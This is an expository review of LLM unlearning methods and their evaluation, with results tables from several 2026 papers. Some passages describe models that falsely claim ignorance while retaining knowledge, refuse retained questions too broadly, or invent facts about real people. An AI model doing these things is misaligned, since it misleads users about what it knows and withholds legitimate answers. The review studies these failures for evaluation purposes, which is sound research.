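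Zhang and colleagues tested RULE on RWKU with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the table, the forget score measures overlap with the true answers, so lower is better. The naturalness score combines an automatic judge's ratings of how readable, helpful and truthful the replies to forget questions are.

| Method | Forget score | Naturalness | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
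| Negative preference optimization with a KL retain term | 45.4 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Refusal fine-tuning only | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| RULE | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| RULE without the first stage | 71.4 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| RULE without boundary questions | 19.9 | 25.4 | 23.6 |

The first stage, refusal fine-tuning, matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already gives occasionally, and models seldom refuse these questions unprompted. Used alone, refusal fine-tuning was too broad, lowering the score on retained questions by ten points. It was also too narrow, because the forget score fell from 70.3 to 43.0 on direct questions but only from 85.6 to 77.1 on fill-in-the-blank prompts. The model had apparently learned to refuse based more on whether a prompt was a question than on its subject. After reinforcement learning, the fill-in-the-blank score was 28.0.

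The boundary questions made the largest difference to the retain score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with questions about another of the benchmark's forget targets, the score fell from 73.7 to 23.6. They call this a collapse into universal refusal, but some replies were probably broken in other ways. A model that refused everything should still have refused the forget questions fluently, and this model scored only 25.4 for naturalness.

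Even with boundary questions, RULE lost 14 points on retained knowledge, slightly more than refusal fine-tuning alone and more than the best versions of negative preference optimization. Its advantage was much more thorough refusal for a similar loss. The boundary questions limited the spread of refusals but did not prevent it entirely.

*ASRU* (2026) applies the same idea to models that also take images. The first stage teaches the model to refuse, and the paper reports that the model then refuses unnecessarily on the retain set. Reinforcement learning follows, rewarding refusals on forget examples and informative answers on boundary examples. The boundary examples are counter-examples retrieved from the retain set because their inputs closely resemble those in the forget set.

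### Leaving the decision to a separate model

*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) produces refusals without training the language model. A separate embedding model compares each incoming question with the stored forget requests. If the highest cosine similarity reaches a threshold, the user gets a stock refusal. Otherwise, the language model answers as usual.

The embedding model must recognise a reworded forget question without matching every question that resembles it. To teach it this, Bae and colleagues started from questions in a public dataset and had a language model write a paraphrase and a look-alike for each. For "When did the Eiffel Tower open?", a paraphrase might be "In what year did the Eiffel Tower first admit visitors?" and a look-alike "Who designed the Eiffel Tower?" The paraphrase also gets a look-alike of its own, which makes three pairs for each original question. The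 loss for a pair is proportional to

$$y\,d^2+(1-y)\max(0,\,m-d)^2,$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance between the two questions, $y$ is 1 for a paraphrase and 0 for a look-alike, and $m$ is a margin. Training pulls paraphrases together and pushes look-alikes apart until their distance reaches the margin. With a margin of 0.5, a look-alike at a distance of 0.2 adds 0.09, and one at 0.5 or more adds nothing.

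Bae and colleagues measured precision, the share of refusals that were correct, and recall, the share of forget questions that the system refused.

| Training of the embedding model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Paraphrases and random other questions | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases and look-alikes | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Training the embedding model with random questions was worse than not training it. Random questions are so easy to tell apart from the original that the model never had to learn fine distinctions, and it came to match anything roughly similar. About four refusals in ten were then mistaken. This is the clearest evidence that training a refusal boundary requires near misses, although it concerns a separate classifier, not a language model's weights.

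CURaTE and refusal fine-tuning differed most on TruthfulQA, where the task was to refuse misleading questions on many subjects. Bae and colleagues divided the questions into three batches of forget requests. After the first batch, refusal fine-tuning had reduced Llama-2-7B's score on look-alike questions from 0.69 to 0.06 and its score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 0.83 to 0.38. With CURaTE, the scores were 0.61 and 0.82. On TOFU, refusal fine-tuning reduced the look-alike score only from 0.62 to 0.60 after the first batch. A likely reason is that TOFU's forget questions can be identified by the names of the forgotten authors, while misleading questions on many topics share no such simple feature.

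Adding a batch of requests took 0.04 seconds, compared with about three minutes for refusal fine-tuning, and the check added 0.01 seconds to each reply. Bae and colleagues have not tested the system against attempts to get around it, or with the thousands or millions of requests that a large service might receive. Because the weights don't change, the language model also retains all its information about the subject to be forgotten.

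### What this implies for the fallback

Answer preservation, RULE and CURaTE all pair a refusal with questions the model must still answer, and the last two work best when those questions are close to the forgotten ones. The fallback in Smoothed Gradient Ascent instead uses refusals for the forget examples with the fewest close neighbours. Some of those examples may have no close neighbours from which the model could learn where to stop refusing.

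This suggests that the fallback puts refusals where they are most likely to spread, but nobody has tested that inference, and there is a reasonable argument against it. A forget question with no close neighbour in the retain set is unlike the questions in that set, so a refusal may have little nearby to damage. This argument is strongest in TOFU, where the retain set covers everything the model learned alongside the forget set. It is weaker for a real model, whose retain set is a small sample of what it knows, because a forget question with no close neighbour in that sample may still be close to thousands of questions that users ask.

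The existing results are inconclusive. With retrieved counter-examples, OPT-2.7B still had a forget-set ROUGE-L of about 0.39 at the most negative smoothing rates, ten times the score after refusal fine-tuning. The model evidently refused much less often, perhaps because few slots used the fallback or because the other counter-examples outweighed it.

A developer could test this directly with little effort by counting the fallback slots, writing several look-alike questions for each forget example, and comparing how often the model refuses them when the example had neighbours and when it had only "I don't know". If refusals were no more common around the fallback examples, the concern would be unfounded, at least for that model and forget set. If they were more common, two further runs would help to identify the cause. One would replace the fallback refusals with invented answers, and the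 other would keep the refusals but add an entity-swapped question with its real answer, as RULE does. If unnecessary refusals fell in both runs, the missing neighbour would be the likely cause.

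## When a refusal hides knowledge that is still there

A model that refuses exactly the questions it should may still contain the answers. This is clear with CURaTE, which never changes the language model's weights. Refusal fine-tuning does change the weights, but it may alter little more than the first words of a reply.

### What a refusal leaves in place

Suppose a model starts its answer to a question with the right name 80% of the time and with a wrong name 20% of the time. After refusal training, it starts with the "I" of a refusal 95% of the time, with the right name 4% of the time and with a wrong name 1% of the time. The right name is still four times as likely as all the wrong names together, so the model will do as well as before on a test that makes it choose among names.

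When a model is trained to refuse with a fixed phrase, the first word largely determines whether it refuses, so the loss is close to zero once the model reliably begins with "I". Training then almost stops, even if the model can still name the right person. Removing the knowledge requires a loss that acts on it directly, for example by lowering the probability of the true answer or by changing the hidden states that the forget text produces.

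*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a model that learned only the first word of its refusal. The model was trained with JensUn, an earlier method whose stock refusal is "No idea". When asked about an episode in Britney Spears's life, it began with "No" and went on to name the lead singer of the band No Doubt.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, which studies models that take images as well as text. Their method makes a model forget invented people, using separate losses for the fact and the refusal. The fact loss lowers the probability of only the words that carry the private detail, such as a name. The refusal loss trains the model to match the predictions of a frozen copy whose prompt states that the information is unavailable.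 They remove the forgotten words from those predictions so that the model doesn't relearn them. A third loss protects retained answers.

They then left out one loss at a time and tested Qwen3-VL-8B. In the forced-choice test, the model had to pick one of four options and could not refuse, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Version | Refusal quality (maximum 5) | Forced choice, forget set (%) | Accuracy, retain set (%) |
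|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 4.42 | 15.8 | 62.3 |
| No fact loss | 4.10 | 50.0 | 49.2 |
| No refusal loss | 1.09 | 58.3 | 60.2 |

Without the fact loss, the model still refused well. GPT-4o-mini, which graded the replies, scored them 4.90 out of 5 for not revealing the answer, the same as for the full method. But when the model had to choose an answer, it picked the right one half the time.

The last row, however, shows that the fact loss alone achieved little, since the model scored 61.7% on ordinary multiple-choice questions about the forget set before unlearning. Only the combination removed the model's preference for the right answer, and it isn't clear why. Even then, accuracy on a separate set of test questions fell only from 60.8% to 40.0%, so some of the knowledge probably survived outside the training questions.

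### Nine methods on hazardous biology

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden knowledge in text-only models, using the biology questions from WMDP. They tested nine methods. One was Yuan and colleagues' refusal fine-tuning with answer preservation. Five were based on gradient ascent: gradient difference, negative preference optimization, SimNPO and two variants. The other three scramble what the model computes or predicts on the forget set: RMU; BLUR, a version of RMU with more protection for retained abilities; and ME+GD, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly.

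Their *rejection rate* is the share of forget questions that the model declines to answer in free text. A program identifies refusals by matching phrases such as "unable to answer". When GPT-4.1-mini judged 4,000 of the same replies, it agreed with 87.6% of the refusals the program had flagged. For multiple-choice accuracy, the evaluator instead takes the most probable of the four options as the model's answer, so a refusal can't affect the score.

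Refusal fine-tuning hardly changed that accuracy. On one model, the rejection rate rose from 5.9% to 15.0%, while accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%. (The model is Llama-3-8B in the table but Qwen3-8B in the accompanying text.) Even if the whole fall came from the questions the model declined, accuracy on those questions would have dropped by less than three percentage points. Gu and colleagues describe the same pattern on Zephyr-7B, which refused more often.

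They also added "I don't know" as a fifth option and measured how often the model picked it. As a control, they replaced it with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California." A model that picks the fifth option because of its meaning should choose "I don't know" much more often than the sentence about the weather.

When the extra option was always last, the second model, trained with negative preference optimization, chose "I don't know" 71.0% of the time. This wasn't good evidence of honesty, because the model chose a sentence about the weather 71.1% of the time when that was the extra option instead. Gradient ascent had suppressed the usual answers and concentrated probability on a few tokens, which happened to favour the last option's letter. Gu and colleagues then shuffled the options, so that a model picking at random would choose the extra option 20% of the time.

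| Method | Chose "I don't know" (%) | Chose the weather sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| RMU | 18.3 | 15.5 |
| Gradient difference | 19.7 | 17.9 |
| Negative preference optimization | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| SimNPO | 20.8 | 19.9 |

The original model came closest to using the option as intended, choosing "I don't know" 2.7 times as often as the weather sentence. After unlearning, the two rates were nearly equal for every method. This is unsurprising for a model that guesses, but the refusal-trained model still had the knowledge. Its two rates may have been close partly because it had become bad at following instructions. On Zephyr, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 99.0% to 26.6%.

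### Adding refusals after RMU

If the trouble with refusal training is that it leaves the knowledge in place, a natural remedy is to remove the knowledge first. Gu and colleagues did this with RMU, the method that steers hidden states towards a random target. It reduces

$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\lVert h_t-c\,u\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at a chosen layer, $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets the length of the target. The target is the same for every token of hazardous text, and a second loss keeps the hidden states of ordinary text close to their original values.

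After RMU, models do little better than guessing on WMDP biology, but they seldom respond with "I don't know". Zephyr with RMU declined only 1.4% of the questions, fewer than before unlearning. In one printed example, the RMU model answers a question about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, with a made-up description of the drug.

RMU followed by refusal fine-tuning raised the rejection rate to 63.4%. After each refusal, Gu and colleagues asked the model in the same conversation whether it was really sure that it didn't know, and told it to reply only "Yes" or "No". They counted a "Yes" or another refusal as standing by the first reply. The *two-round rejection rate* is the share of all questions on which the model refused to answer and then stood by its refusal.

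Out of 1,000 questions, this model would decline 634. When asked whether it was sure, it would confirm 262 of those refusals. In the other 372 cases, it would answer no, express doubt or write something the scoring program couldn't interpret. The two-round rate is therefore 26.2%.

A likely reason is that the training data paired single questions with refusals. The model learned to begin its reply to a biology question with a refusal, but the follow-up is a different kind of question. The training didn't teach the model to connect its follow-up answer with what it could or couldn't recall.

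The drop from 63.4% to 26.2% doesn't show that the model knew the answers. The follow-up question allows only "Yes" or "No", so the response can't contain the missing answer. The question is also about whether the model is sure it doesn't know, but Gu and colleagues taught refusals that don't claim ignorance, such as "I'm not able to discuss topics related to biological warfare or bioterrorism". A model that refused on those grounds could reasonably answer "No".

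The scoring rules are also ambiguous, because the program that detects refusals counts a bare "No." as a refusal. Read literally, the rules would count either permitted answer as maintaining the refusal, which is hard to reconcile with the model maintaining only 41% of its refusals.

The test still shows that a refusal can be unreliable even when the model has little knowledge to hide. A steady refusal is also not evidence of forgetting, since Zephyr maintained 83% of its few refusals before any unlearning.

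Peleg and colleagues used 25 facts about the Challenger disaster to test whether RMU removes knowledge or only blocks the most direct way to elicit it. Their direct questions name the disaster and ask for a fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. Reverse questions give the fact and ask for the shuttle. Indirect questions identify the disaster only by a clue, such as its date. The researchers counted a fact as known if the model revealed it in reply to any of several wordings.

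| Llama-3.2-3B | Direct (%) | Direct or indirect (%) | Reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| RMU | 8 | 68 | 96 |
| Negative preference optimization | 8 | 12 | 0 |

RMU's training included reverse questions, yet the model could still answer nearly all of them afterward. This result may not carry over to WMDP, because the questions cover historical facts rather than hazardous biology, and RMU was the only method that didn't improve substantially with this training set. But it is a good reason not to treat chance-level accuracy on one set of questions as proof that RMU removed the underlying knowledge.

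### Training the internal state

Gu and colleagues designed ReVa to make refusals steadier by training hidden states instead of phrases. It starts from a model already trained with RMU. The team wrote 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois. They gave the model these questions with a long instruction to admit when it didn't know. At each layer, they recorded the hidden state at the last token before each reply and averaged the 20 states to get a refusal vector $r$.

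The training loss is the same as RMU's, with $r$ in place of the random direction $u$. Hazardous text now moves the model towards the state it was in just before generating a reply that admits ignorance. Because the loss applies to the text of the forget set and not to a particular reply, the refusal should depend less on how someone asks. Training with ReVa took about 6 minutes on two graphics processors, compared with 211 minutes for refusal fine-tuning.

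| Zephyr-7B | Rejection rate (%) | Two-round rate (%) | Refusals it stood by (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9 | 1.5 | 83 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 | 14 |
| RMU, then refusal fine-tuning | 63.4 | 26.2 | 41 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 | 75 |
| BLUR | 8.8 | 6.6 | 76 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 | 98 |

After RMU, ReVa produced about as many refusals as fine-tuning did, but the model maintained far more of them. ReVa combined with BLUR did best, though the model already maintained its refusals much more often after BLUR alone than after RMU alone. Gu and colleagues don't report results for refusal fine-tuning on top of BLUR, which would show how much of the 63.0% is due to ReVa.

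When follow-up questions were reworded, the rejection rate for ReVa fell from 64.0% in the first round to 51.5%, 41.2%, 31.8% and finally 25.5% in the fifth. The model also rarely chose "I don't know" in the multiple-choice test. The rate is 7.2% in one table and 3.2% in another, both well below the 20% expected from random choice. ReVa seems to have made the model more likely to decline in free text without giving it a general ability to report a lack of knowledge.

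ReVa depends on the earlier unlearning step. When Gu and colleagues applied it directly to the original Zephyr, the rejection rate was only 2.4% and multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 64.7%. They call this superficial refusal, although the model rarely refused.

The refusal vector probably also includes the shared format and the long instruction, because Gu and colleagues averaged the hidden states for unanswerable questions without subtracting those for ordinary ones. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that pushing hazardous text towards a refusal direction can make an unlearned model decline harmless instructions. ReVa shows little sign of this in a test of general knowledge, where the model answered 1,592 questions correctly, compared with 1,591 before unlearning.

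### Refusing above an energy threshold

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, also combine removal with refusal, but leave the refusal to a separate check on the model's logits. At each position in a reply, they calculate the free energy

$$E=-T\log\sum_{v}e^{z_v/T},$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum covers the whole vocabulary and $T$ is a constant, normally 1. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 10, 2 and 1, the energy is about −10.0. With logits of 3, 2 and 1, it is about −3.4. Yang and colleagues take low energy as a sign that the model has a definite answer and high energy as a sign that it doesn't.

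Training raises the energy of forget answers and keeps that of retained answers low. The boundaries come from the original model. At each position, Yang and colleagues sort its logits and split them into a top and a bottom half. The energy of the top half gives the boundary $m_r$ for retained text, and the energy of the bottom half gives the boundary $m_u$ for forget text. The energy loss is

$$L_{\text{energy}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\sum_i\max(0,\,m_u^i-E_i)^2+\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\sum_j\max(0,\,E_j-m_r^j)^2,$$

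and they add ordinary training on the retain set. If the original logits for a forget token are 10, 8, 2 and 1, the energy starts at about −10.1. The bottom half gives a boundary of about −2.3, so the initial penalty is about 61. It reaches zero once the energy has risen to −2.3.

After unlearning, the model writes a reply and the system averages the five highest token energies in it. If the average is above a threshold halfway between the typical boundaries for forget and retained text, the system replaces the reply with a refusal. On TOFU's 5% task with Llama-3.2-3B, a threshold of −20.6 separated the two groups completely. Forget answers averaged −12.1 and none scored below −15.6, while no retained answer scored above −23.9.

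Energy, however, is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 but leaves every probability unchanged, so a model could in principle cross the boundary without becoming less likely to give the right answer. The multiple-choice results on WMDP are therefore important, because they depend on how the model ranks the options.

| Test | Before | RMU | Distinguishable Deletion |
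|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, accuracy (%) | 64.6 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity, accuracy (%) | 39.2 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| MMLU, accuracy (%) | 58.5 | 49.4 | 52.6 |
| MUSE-News, forgotten articles | 62.9 | 34.7 | 0.8 |
| MUSE-News, retained articles | 54.3 | 34.8 | 39.1 |
| TOFU 10%, erasure (maximum 10) | 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| TOFU 10%, retention (maximum 10) | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| TOFU 10%, reply quality (maximum 10) | 6.1 | 0.3 | 8.7 |

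On WMDP, biology accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, so the method did more than shift the logits. It did no better than RMU on this test, but it preserved more general ability. On TOFU, Llama-3.1-8B lost almost none of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

The very low score on forgotten news articles is far below the retrained model's 33.1, and a stock refusal alone could produce it, so it is less impressive than it looks. The erasure score can go past the retrained model's level in the same way. With Llama-3.2-1B, Distinguishable Deletion scored 9.3 out of 10, while the retrained model scored 0.31 out of 1 on the closely related measure that Dorna and colleagues used.

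The design of the reply-quality score also favours the method. GPT-4o gave high relevance marks to replies that refuse and refer to the question, and the refusal templates copy the whole question into the reply. Most of the templates give copyright, privacy or policy as the reason for refusing, so they contain no claim about what the model knows.

### What a test must include

Before counting a refusal as forgetting, a developer should give the model the declined questions again in a form that doesn't allow it to refuse. With four options, a simple correction separates knowledge from lucky guesses. If the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly, and its accuracy is $a$, the share of answers it knows is

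$$k=\frac{a-0.25}{0.75}.$$

The version that Chen and colleagues trained without the fact loss scored 50%, which implies that it could answer about a third of the questions without guessing. The refusal-trained model in *Unlearners Can Lie* scored 70.7%, which implies that it could answer 61% without guessing, the same as before unlearning. These figures are averages over all the questions. Accuracy on only the refused questions would be more informative, and the same data should be enough to calculate it.

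An accuracy of 25% or less doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because the right answer may have become the least likely option, as Scholten and colleagues saw after negative preference optimization. Chen and colleagues checked for this by ranking the four options by likelihood. With their full method, the right answer came first 15.8% of the time, second and third 30.0% each, and last 24.2%. Always picking the second-ranked or third-ranked option would therefore give the right answer 30.0% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. They also rotated the options to check that the model wasn't simply avoiding one position.

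The questions should include reverse and indirect ones, since RMU passed on direct questions but failed on the others. Even so, free-text questions of all three kinds are not enough. After unlearning with JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own refusal method, the model revealed none of the 25 Challenger facts in reply to any of them. The model may have lost the facts or learned to refuse very thoroughly, and only a forced-choice test could show which.

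Retained questions need the same treatment. When Chen and colleagues removed the loss that protects retained answers, the model had the best forgetting scores in their comparison, with a forced-choice accuracy of 8.3% and a perfect refusal score, but it also refused every retained question. A test that offers "I don't know" as an option also needs an irrelevant option as a control, because a damaged model may pick either.

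A free-text follow-up is useful for checking whether a refusal lasts, but it should ask for the fact again in different words. The evaluator should then record refusals, invented answers and true answers separately. Asking only whether the model is sure does not distinguish invented answers from true ones, although the two have very different consequences for privacy and safety.

Even a model that passes all these tests may have only suppressed the knowledge. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that further training can often restore it. In their test on Yi-6B, a small open model, a single round of gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set but barely changed the hidden states. An evaluation should therefore report whether forgetting survives later training, particularly if the developer plans to release the weights or keep updating the model.

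## What an unlearned model should say

Even if the knowledge is really gone, people may still ask about it, so the developer has to decide how the model should reply. Researchers disagree. Some want the model to answer as the retrained model would, even when that answer is made up. Others want it to admit ignorance or give a relevant reply that leaves out the details.

Mekala and colleagues leave open whether a model should say "I don't know" to every question about a forgotten subject or behave like a retrained model, "which may hallucinate". They suggest that developers first remove the knowledge and then train the model to behave as the developers prefer. But AltPO teaches the model invented answers while removing the knowledge, so a developer who wants different behavior would have to undo part of that training.

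### Matching the retrained model

Cong and colleagues want the unlearned model to give every possible answer with exactly the same probability as the retrained model would. By this standard, refusal is the right target only when the retrained model would refuse.

They also prove a lower bound on the error. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the retrained model gives something other than a refusal, and let $\alpha$ be the highest probability of a non-refusal that the unlearning method allows. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\rho$, the total variation distance between the retrained and unlearned models is at least $\rho-\alpha$. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to any one set of answers, and the gap for the set of all non-refusals is already at least $\rho-\alpha$. If the retrained model attempts an answer 90% of the time and the refusal-trained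 model only 5%, the distance is at least 0.85 out of a possible 1.

The argument is most persuasive when the retain set also supports the answer. Suppose a deleted news report and a retained encyclopedia article state the same fact. The retrained model would still have learned the fact from the article, so an unlearned model that refused to give it would have forgotten too much. *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) points out that the retrained model also provides a concrete baseline. Honesty and vagueness provide no such baseline, so the developer has to write the target replies.

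But the retrained baseline often makes things up. Cong and colleagues asked several models for a book by Xin Lee Williams, one of TOFU's invented authors, on the same theme as "The Town That Drowned". The original model correctly named "The Village That Vanished". The retrained model, which had never seen the author, answered "The Drowned Cathedral" just as confidently. When asked for the full name of a leadership writer born in Taipei, the retrained model gave "Chien-Ming Li" instead of Hsiao Yun-Hwa. EASE, the team's own method, gave "Chien-Ming Lin", which is close to the retrained model's answer but equally unhelpful to the person asking.

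The retrained model can also be vague. When asked which literary award Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won and whether Jane Morrison, a retained author, had ever used a pseudonym, it replied that he "was associated with several French-language literary awards" and answered correctly about Morrison. After negative preference optimization, the model declined to discuss Al-Kuwaiti and left out Morrison. A refusal can therefore withhold an answer that the model should have kept.

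The main objection is that nobody chose the retrained model's answers for their merit. If its training taught it to guess, a model that copies it faithfully will guess too. Retraining also protects privacy less than it seems to. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts data from a retrained model when the attacker can also see the earlier version's logits. This threat is realistic for models with public weights, because people who downloaded the old version can keep it.

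### Admitting ignorance

Gu and colleagues consider a reply about forgotten knowledge dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the old fact or invents a substitute. They also consider it dishonest for the model to say it doesn't know and then back down when someone rewords the question or mildly follows up. The definition covers only factual and high-risk questions, so a model may still give varied answers to creative requests.

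Under this definition, the name replacement in *Who's Harry Potter?* is dishonest. Gu and colleagues argue that a made-up substitute misleads a user more than admitting uncertainty does. A user who reads a fluent description of the wrong drug has no reason to look elsewhere, as they might after reading "I don't know."

Mekala and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They expect a model to give plausible, relevant answers even about people it has never encountered, and count failure to do so as lost utility. "The Drowned Cathedral" would pass their test of reply quality but fail the honesty test. The retrained model would fail the honesty test too, so better training can't satisfy both teams while that model invents answers. The conflict disappears if it admits ignorance about unfamiliar subjects.

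"I don't know" is an honest response only if the model lacks the knowledge, so it is false when the model still picks the right answer from four options. "I can't discuss that" makes no claim about what the model knows, so it can be accurate whether or not unlearning worked, provided there is a rule against discussing the subject.

### Relevant but vague answers

Xu and colleagues want a reply that reveals nothing private, fits the question and reads fluently. For example, if a user asks how fans can contact Priya Gupta, they recommend answering that fans can use "conventional electronic communication channels".

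This seems to avoid the main faults of the alternatives, because it invents no address and doesn't end the conversation as a refusal might. It is also easier to defend than an invented fact if someone later checks it.

However, a person who knew nothing about Priya Gupta could have written the same reply. It tells a fan nothing useful, and its smooth wording may hide that the model has withheld or lost the answer. It also implies that she accepts messages from fans, which may be false. A reply that admitted the answer was missing and suggested asking her publisher, if she has one, would be more useful.

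Xu and colleagues also say that an unlearned model should ideally behave exactly like the retrained one. Their recommended reply may not meet that standard, because a model trained on many questions whose answers are email addresses would probably make up an address for Priya Gupta. The retrained model gave a vague reply about literary awards, but that doesn't mean it would answer every question vaguely.

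### False answers about real people

Invented answers about real people may conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the same law that gives people a right to erasure. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. A developer who responds to an erasure request by teaching the model a false biography could satisfy the request but breach the accuracy requirement.

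In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his children and tried to kill a third. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. The complaint centred on accuracy, and noyb argued that a general warning about possible mistakes does not excuse false personal data.

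This complaint is an allegation and did not concern unlearning, but it is relevant because ChatGPT gave a confident answer about someone it had little information about, as retrained models often do. ChatGPT's invention was accidental, whereas a developer who trains a model on invented facts about a real person produces them deliberately, which seems harder to defend. Choosing harmless details reduces the damage, but the accuracy principle also covers errors that aren't defamatory.

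Mekala and colleagues recognise the risk of misinformation. Because training on several alternate answers makes the model less confident, they suggest that software could block its low-confidence replies.

They did not test such a filter. Some invented replies may have high probabilities, as the retrained model's did. A correct reply can also have a low probability if there are many ways to word it. A developer would have to measure how many false answers the filter catches and how many true ones it blocks.

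If the filter worked, it would have an advantage over refusal training. It would apply to every question, so users would see the same message for a forgotten person as for one the model had never heard of. But it would protect only models that users reach through the developer's own service, because anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without it.

### How replies reveal unlearning

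A refusal can reveal that someone asked for information to be removed. How much it reveals depends on how often the model refuses similar questions about other people. Suppose that one in 1,000 little-known people has had their data removed, and that the model refuses 90% of questions about those people. If the model normally guesses, and refuses only 0.1% of questions about everyone else, a refusal means there is a 47% chance that the person's data were removed. If it regularly admits ignorance, and refuses half the questions about everyone else, the chance is only about 0.2%.

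Models may show signs of unlearning even in replies to unrelated questions. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell an unlearned model from the original, using either the model's written reply or its activations just before it calculates the logits. They tested two unlearning methods, RMU and negative preference optimization, with questions from WMDP, whose subject was the target of unlearning, and from MMLU. They report more than 90% accuracy even on questions unrelated to the forgotten data, and larger models were easier to identify.

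A classifier's accuracy at detecting unlearning from written replies varies widely. Papernotes' summary, *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, lists 54% accuracy for RMU on Zephyr-7B with ordinary questions, where guessing would give 50%, and 96% for RMU on Yi-34B. The classifier detected negative preference optimization on Zephyr 99–100% of the time. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on ordinary questions was 79% when the classifier's training data included both hazardous and ordinary questions, but 52% when it included only hazardous ones.

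These experiments don't show which counter-examples are easiest to detect, because neither method trains the model on replacement answers. The classifiers learned to separate an unlearned model from the original. A retrained model also differs from the original, so their success doesn't prove that a classifier could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. An attacker would also need labelled replies from both the unlearned and original models, although the classifiers sometimes worked on models other than the one they were trained on.

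Knowing that a model has undergone unlearning is less damaging than knowing what it forgot. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could find the forgotten question. They attacked 258 models and identified forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy.

Obtaining that figure requires access to the weights. *FUMA*, a student version of the same project by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, describes the main test. Llama-2-7B unlearned a single question and answer through gradient difference, and the attacker had to pick the forgotten question from five. With GPT-4 as the attacker, seeing only the questions and the model's replies, the pick was right 22.5% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. When all five questions were about the same subject and GPT-4 had two guesses, it was right 52% of the time, compared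 with 40% by chance.

With access to the weights, the attacker could measure how strongly each question would change different parts of the model. The best attack compared the small adapter layers that Mou and colleagues had added for unlearning with the rest of the model, and was right 99% of the time. In another test, it picked the forgotten question from 2,878 possibilities 90% of the time. Merging the adapter into the main weights might weaken this attack, because a simpler attack that ignored the adapter was right only 35–41% of the time.

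Plausible replies may hide which question the model has unlearned from people who can only talk to it, while a conspicuous refusal would not. Once the weights are public, the choice of reply matters much less for secrecy because an attacker can examine the weights directly.

### A private person

Yoon and colleagues argue that developers use the word "unlearning" for several tasks with different goals. They pair privacy with likeness to the retrained model, safety with refusal, copyright with suppression of the text, and knowledge updates with editing. These pairings are a sensible starting point, but the one for privacy is the hardest to apply literally. A retrained model might invent an address or a criminal record, which is unlikely to satisfy a person who asked for erasure.

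For a private person, the best counter-example is an admission of ignorance, such as "I don't have reliable information about this person." It makes no false claim about the person's life, and a well-behaved retrained model ought to give the same answer. A vague answer is riskier because it may contain hints, like the "prominent European city" that ReLearn substituted for a Stockholm address.

The developer could train the model to give this same refusal when asked about invented names or real people it has no data on, so that a refusal would be only weak evidence of a removal request. To limit over-refusal, the training would also need questions about similar people the model does know, paired with the correct answers. The developer would need to test this combination separately, because teaching a model to refuse more names could easily make it refuse too many.

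### A copyrighted novel

Copyright mainly protects the author's wording, and readers are free to discuss the plot. The retain set probably contains reviews and summaries of any well-known novel, so even the retrained model would know much of the story. A model that refused every question about the book would be less useful without protecting the text any better.

Generated counter-examples work best when a prompt contains the opening of a passage, which the model should learn to continue in different words. The request is for fiction, so an invented continuation doesn't mislead anyone about the world. But the model should keep its true answers to questions about the plot, because teaching it that Harry Potter attends Mystic Academy would only spread a false statement about the book.

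If a settlement required the developer to remove everything the model learned from the book, the retrained model would be the right comparison. The developer would then need to know which facts from the book also appear in the retained reviews. Retrieved passages from other novels could help preserve the model's ability to write fiction, but they don't supply a new continuation for the protected passage.

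### Hazardous knowledge

A developer who removes instructions for making a pathogen has little reason to make the model behave like one retrained without them. The purpose is to prevent harm, and a convincing but false protocol could injure someone who tried it or mislead a legitimate researcher. A vague answer may help someone with bad intentions narrow their search, and it gives a student no clear sign that the subject is off limits.

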